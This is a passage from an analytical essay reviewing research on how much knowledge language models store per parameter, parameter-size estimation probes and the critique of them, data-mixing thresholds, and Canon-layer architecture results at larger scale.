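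Their belief amounts to about 0.7 bits per word. As a rough comparison, the sample biography of Anya Forger has 54 words and 47.6 bits of knowledge apart from her name, or about 0.9 bits per word. At that density, Wikipedia and the textbooks would hold about 18 billion bits, and a model would need 9 billion parameters. Real articles repeat one another and contain many words that state no new fact, which would lower the total. It is unclear how to count their explanations and arguments, which don't break down neatly into names, attributes and values. The estimate could easily be within a factor of a few of the right number, but it is too uncertain to show that 7 billion parameters are enough.

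The training condition is a bigger obstacle. The capital of the United States may well appear 1,000 times in one pass through Wikipedia, as the authors suggest, but the founding year of a small museum will not. If every fact had only 100 exposures, the same model would store about 7 billion bits, half the amount claimed.

### Guessing the size of commercial models

If storage per parameter is fixed, it should be possible to estimate a model's size from how much it knows. Bojie Li (2026), chief scientist of the company Pine AI and not the Li of the "Physics" papers, tried this in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* for models whose makers keep their size secret. Bojie Li wrote 1,400 questions about increasingly obscure facts, such as a little-known researcher's field, and gave them to 89 open models of known size. Accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters,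 and the fitted line explained most of the variation (R² = 0.917). Extending the line to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave an estimate of 9.7 trillion parameters.

In *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, the LessWrong users Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) soon found that the code behind the estimate raised negative scores to zero, although the paper stated that it did not. The scoring penalised wrong answers, so this helped small models most, because they guess wrongly more often. It made the line too flat, so large models looked larger than they should. About 9% of the questions were also ambiguous or had wrong answers. With both problems corrected, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. Sturb and LawrenceC do not trust that number either, and present it as evidence that the method is too sensitive to such choices. In a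 reply to the post, Bojie Li agreed that the method cannot yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised paper drops the penalty, uses 93 open models (R² = 0.910) and gives GPT-5.5 a range of 1.5 to 15 trillion.

Neither version tests the two-bit constant, because the method compares accuracy with the logarithm of model size without measuring how many bits a model has stored. If the true constant were 3.6 bits per parameter, the fitted line and the size estimates would be the same.

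In the study, larger models clearly know more, across many developers. But the straight line is partly a product of the design. Bojie Li sorted the questions into seven levels of difficulty, mostly according to which of a series of ever larger models could answer them, and gave each level equal weight. Each model in the series was several times larger than the one before, so accuracy was bound to rise in rough steps as size multiplied. The line therefore can't show that stored knowledge grows in direct proportion to the number of parameters, which is what Part 3.3 found for biographies.

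A different result from the study offers more support. Among open models of the same size, newer ones did no better on these questions than older ones, though they did much better on tests of reasoning. Sturb and LawrenceC tried to overturn this finding with several alternative analyses and could not. A fixed storage capacity per parameter would explain it. However, developers may have had little reason to teach their models more obscure facts, in which case the models could have unused capacity.

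## Do the findings hold for larger models and natural text, and is "physics" the right word?

Allen-Zhu and Li measured two bits of knowledge per parameter in models trained only on biographies. Commercial models are trained on ordinary text, where facts are scattered. Less than 0.1% of the tokens in the training data of OLMo 2, a recent family of open models, come from Wikipedia. Researchers have therefore tested whether the results hold when other text surrounds the facts, and whether they hold in larger models.

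### Facts mixed with other text

Allen-Zhu and Li ran a first test themselves in Part 3.3. One-eighth of the training tokens came from the biographies they wanted the model to learn, and seven-eighths came from "junk". The junk consisted of more invented biographies rather than web text. It covered another 100 million people, too many for the model to learn much about any of them.

With 100 exposures to each useful biography, junk data cut capacity for the useful facts 20-fold. The loss shrank to 3-fold at 300 exposures, 1.5-fold at 600 and 1.3-fold at 1,000. The last figure understates the loss because all four use the same baseline, a model trained without junk for only 100 exposures, which stores about one bit per parameter. At 1,000 exposures the model trained with junk therefore stored about 0.8 bits per parameter, against about two without junk, so the loss at equal exposure was still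 about 2.6-fold.

When the researchers put a special token in front of every useful biography, the loss of capacity at 100 exposures fell from 20-fold to 2-fold. They compare this to putting "wikipedia.org" in front of each Wikipedia paragraph. Nothing in the training indicated that the marked texts were the useful ones. Junk about only 1,000 people, repeated endlessly, did no harm. The damage therefore depends on what the other text is like, and web text resembles neither kind of junk.

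Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed synthetic biographies into large public collections of real web text and trained models of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on the mixture. The mixing ratio is the share of training tokens that comes from the biographies.

They saw sudden thresholds where Allen-Zhu and Li had found steady growth. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on 1.28 million biographies, scored no better than chance at mixing ratios up to 0.3, and about 80% at 0.4. Changing the number of biographies had an equally abrupt effect. At a ratio of 0.2, the same model scored 1.2% when the data covered 800,000 people and 39.8% when it covered 720,000. Leaving out a tenth of the people raised the score this much because each remaining person appeared slightly more often.

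Longer training barely helped below the threshold. At a ratio of 0.2, a 70-million-parameter model had learned almost nothing after about 3,000 exposures to each biography, three times the number that yields two bits per parameter when training on biographies alone. The 410-million-parameter model had learned almost nothing after about 200 exposures. Lack of capacity can't explain this, because by Part 3.3's way of counting, the smaller model's 320,000 biographies hold less than 20 million bits, and at two bits per parameter it could store 140 million.

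### Why the threshold is sudden

Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by how a model divides its capacity. Training lowers the average prediction error over all the text, so each extra bit of capacity is best used where it lowers that error most. Using it to store a biographical fact lowers the error in proportion to how often that fact appears. Using it on web text lowers the error a lot in a small model, which still has common patterns to learn, and less in a large one. A small model should therefore use all its capacity on web text. Once a model is large enough that extra capacity would lower the average error more if used on biographies than on web text, the biographies become worth learning. Because they are all equally frequent, they all become worth learning at the same model size.

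If the error on web text falls with capacity M as C + A × M^(−α), where C, A and α are constants, then one more bit of capacity reduces the error by an amount proportional to M^(−α−1). The minimum frequency at which a fact must appear for the model to learn it is proportional to the same quantity. The researchers estimated α at 0.283 from the error on web text, which predicts that this minimum frequency falls with an exponent of 1.283. When they varied how often different biographies appeared, they measured an exponent of 1.152. At the measured value, a model ten times larger can learn facts that are roughly 14 times rarer.

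They also checked the formula on real facts using PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions drawn from Wikidata, with Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for how often each fact appears in training data. For the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, they found the popularity above which a model answered 60% of questions correctly. This popularity level fell with model size roughly as a power law, though at a different rate in each family. The result supports the link between a model's size and how rare a fact it can learn. It doesn't show that the threshold is sudden, because a gradual decline in accuracy would also cross 60% at a point that moved as models grew. Gu and colleagues expect mixed sources such as Wikipedia to blur the effect, since different kinds of knowledge may have different thresholds.

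The evidence from their largest models is also limited. They trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model on only 2 billion tokens, with 20,000 biographies, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model on only 1 billion tokens, with 10,000 biographies. Both showed a threshold, but developers train models of that size on a thousand times as much text.

A small model may learn nothing from a dataset from which a larger one would learn a great deal, so a developer who tests data on small models could discard useful data by mistake. Gu and colleagues found similar thresholds for a skill as well as for facts, when they mixed in exercises on calculating the slope of a line. Their result counts against using the two-bit figure to predict what a model will learn from a mixture. But they used Allen-Zhu and Li's kind of data, so the result also supports using synthetic biographies as a research tool.

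### Rewriting real documents

Part 3.1 found that models can use a fact only if the training data restates it in varied wording, and developers now rewrite real documents on a large scale. Nemotron-CC, a web corpus from Nvidia, combines strict filtering with rewriting by a language model, and Allen-Zhu counts it as an application of Part 3.1. Nvidia trained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each. It reported an average benchmark score of 60.1 with Nemotron-CC, against 57.0 and 53.2 with two corpora that were filtered but not rewritten. The filtering also differed, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the rewriting contributed.

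Gu and colleagues ran a more specific test using Wikipedia biographies of about 275,000 real people. They had a Llama model paraphrase each biography ten times, then continued training a 410-million-parameter model on a mixture that was one-tenth biographies. The model learned slowly, even though every biography came in eleven wordings. When they added very short restatements of each person's name, birth date and occupation, amounting to 30% of the original biographies' tokens, the model learned 20 times as many facts at the same mixing ratio. The short versions let each fact appear more often within the same number of tokens. Varied wording may therefore be necessary for usable knowledge, but it isn't sufficient at a low mixing ratio.

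### Canon layers at larger scale

The fullest evidence that synthetic results carry over comes from Parts 4.1 and 4.2, which compare architectures. For each token, a Canon layer computes a learned weighted sum of the activations at that token and the three before it, then adds the result to the token's activations. A full set of these layers increases the parameter count of the transformers in Part 4.2 by at most 0.15%.

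In the synthetic tasks, Canon layers let transformers follow chains of links two to four times as long. They also changed the ranking among "linear" models, which compress all earlier tokens into a fixed-size memory, whereas a transformer can look back at each one. With Canon layers, the simplest linear design, gated linear attention (GLA), matched the more elaborate Gated DeltaNet (GDN) and beat Mamba2.

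Allen-Zhu first looked for these effects in models of 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens of web text. Most of the effects were too small to distinguish from the variation between random seeds, which changed scores by up to 9 points on a test of extracting information from documents. Canon layers brought no clear gain to ordinary transformers. Some trends reappeared. Linear models were worse at finding facts in a passage, and transformers with Canon layers handled long texts better when they relied less on their usual encoding of word order.

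In Part 4.2 (2026), Allen-Zhu trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on one or two trillion tokens from Nemotron-CC. Sixteen were transformers, in eight pairs with and without Canon layers, and the Canon version had the higher average score across 13 benchmarks in every pair. At 8 billion parameters, the average was 67.7 with Canon layers and 66.9 without. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the Canon model reached the ordinary model's final score with about 28% fewer training tokens.

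The linear models also behaved largely as predicted. GDN led GLA by up to 1.1 points on the benchmark average without extra Canon layers, but the two were within 0.3 points at every size with them. In a simple retrieval test, the prompt stated five people's birth years, scattered through 500 tokens of Wikipedia text, and asked for one of them. Transformers answered at least 99.5% of the questions correctly, and linear models between 72% and 98%.

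| Prediction from small synthetic models | 1.3 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, 1 to 2 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Canon layers improve transformers | No clear gain | Gain in all eight pairs |
| Canon layers help GLA most, then GDN, then Mamba2 | Not visible | True of training loss, but not of benchmarks at 3 billion |
| With Canon layers, GLA matches GDN and beats Mamba2 | Within the noise | Yes, on the benchmark average |
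| Linear models retrieve facts from a passage less reliably | Yes, but less clearly | Yes |
| Linear models learn multi-step retrieval more slowly | All models near chance | Nearly all models near chance |

This is a good record, though Part 4.2 slightly overstates it. Allen-Zhu reports that the order in the second row held "at every size", but at 3 billion parameters Mamba2 gained 1.2 points on the benchmark average and GDN only 0.5. Part 4.1 concluded from the synthetic tasks that adding Canon layers to linear models "never hurts". In the larger runs, Mamba2 with 1.3 billion parameters scored 2 to 3 points lower on MMLU with Canon layers than without them throughout the second half of training. Allen-Zhu calls this a genuine regression, but leaves the "never hurts" claim out of the paper's list of tested predictions.

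A prediction is also more impressive if it comes before the result. Part 4.1 did not include the synthetic results for GDN until its second version, and the current version already mentions the matching result from the larger models, so the papers don't show that the prediction came first.

The transformers with Canon layers also used a reduced encoding of word order, so the comparison tests the two changes together. Each 8-billion-parameter run cost about $100,000, and Allen-Zhu tried two or three learning rates per model instead of repeating runs with new seeds. However, the gain appeared in all eight pairs, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

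No outside group appears to have published a test at this scale. Forgather's *Canon Layer Experiments* uses models with only 4 million parameters. Allen-Zhu points to two much larger open models, Inkling and Marin, whose developers have added similar short convolutions (weighted sums over neighbouring tokens). Their adoption suggests interest but doesn't measure the benefit. The code, the training curves and the weights of the 16 transformers are public, so others can check much of the work.

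This evidence supports the claim that rankings between architectures transfer. None of the 64 runs measured how many bits a model stores per parameter, or looked inside a model for the silent planning that the iGSM probes suggest. Accepting every result in Part 4.2 is therefore compatible with rejecting the two-bit law and doubting the probes.

### When no effect appears

Allen-Zhu set out to judge the synthetic tasks against training on natural text, but by the end of Part 4.2 considers the synthetic tasks better for telling architectures apart, at a hundredth to a thousandth of the cost per run. The main argument is that Canon layers showed no visible benefit to transformers after 100 billion tokens but a clear one after a trillion, so the earlier failure to find a benefit was not evidence against it. The larger runs also used a better corpus, and Allen-Zhu can't say which change made the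 difference, but the conclusion about Canon layers is sound.

The same reasoning also makes it hard to refute predictions that no larger run has confirmed. In the synthetic tasks, transformers follow chains of links much further than linear models do. To test for this in models trained on web text, Allen-Zhu gave them three people's birth years, said that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three, and asked for the birth year of one of the second group. Almost every model stayed near the 33% expected from guessing, and Allen-Zhu concludes that the experiment could not distinguish between the architectures. That may well be right, but if a difference confirms the prediction and its absence is blamed on poor measurement, no result at that scale can count against the prediction. The one exception fits the prediction, since with no background text the 8-billion-parameter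 transformers scored about 50%, while the linear models stayed within five points of chance.

Researchers could run a fairer test by mixing enough two-step questions into web text for the models to learn the skill, and then checking whether transformers learn it faster. Allen-Zhu recommends that developers include such examples early in pretraining, but all 64 models trained on the same corpus, so the runs don't test this advice. The number of examples would matter, because a small share might teach a small model nothing if the thresholds that Gu and colleagues found for slope exercises also apply here.

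### Is it physics?

Allen-Zhu compares the synthetic tasks to frictionless planes and vacuum chambers, which remove complications to reveal first principles, and likens the controlled comparison of architectures to Galileo's experiment at the Tower of Pisa. These analogies are a reasonable defence of simple experiments, but they are less convincing as a defence of "universal laws", Allen-Zhu's stated aim in the abstract of the ICML tutorial.

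A frictionless plane is useful in physics because physicists can later add a term for friction and predict how a real block slides. Experiments on artificial data similarly need a way to account for what the data leaves out, so that their results can predict how models trained on natural text behave.

Gu and colleagues come closest to a quantitative test. They added web text to the synthetic training data, found that knowledge no longer grew linearly with model size, and derived a formula whose predicted exponent was about 11% above the measured one. Canon layers passed a looser test, in which the synthetic tasks predicted which designs would do better but not by how much. Models with Canon layers handled reasoning chains two to four times as long in the synthetic tasks and gained about one point on ordinary benchmarks, but there is no known rule for converting one improvement into the other.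 The saving of about 30% in training tokens was a new measurement, which Allen-Zhu had not calculated from the small models.

Ziming Liu (2025), in *Physics of AI Requires Mindset Shifts*, thinks that AI research is still largely at the stage of Tycho Brahe, who recorded the positions of the planets before Kepler found regularities in the records and Newton explained them. He considers even the field's observations primitive, because most researchers watch only a few measures of performance. He calls Allen-Zhu's work excellent, and his one reservation is that people who admire it often can't see how to start doing something similar.

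Liu wants researchers to build more toy models and study them from every angle before moving to realistic systems. He blames much of the problem on academic publishing, where a paper on a new phenomenon usually has to show that it is universal or surprising. On that view, a careful result about small models and invented biographies is worth having even if it never holds for all language models.
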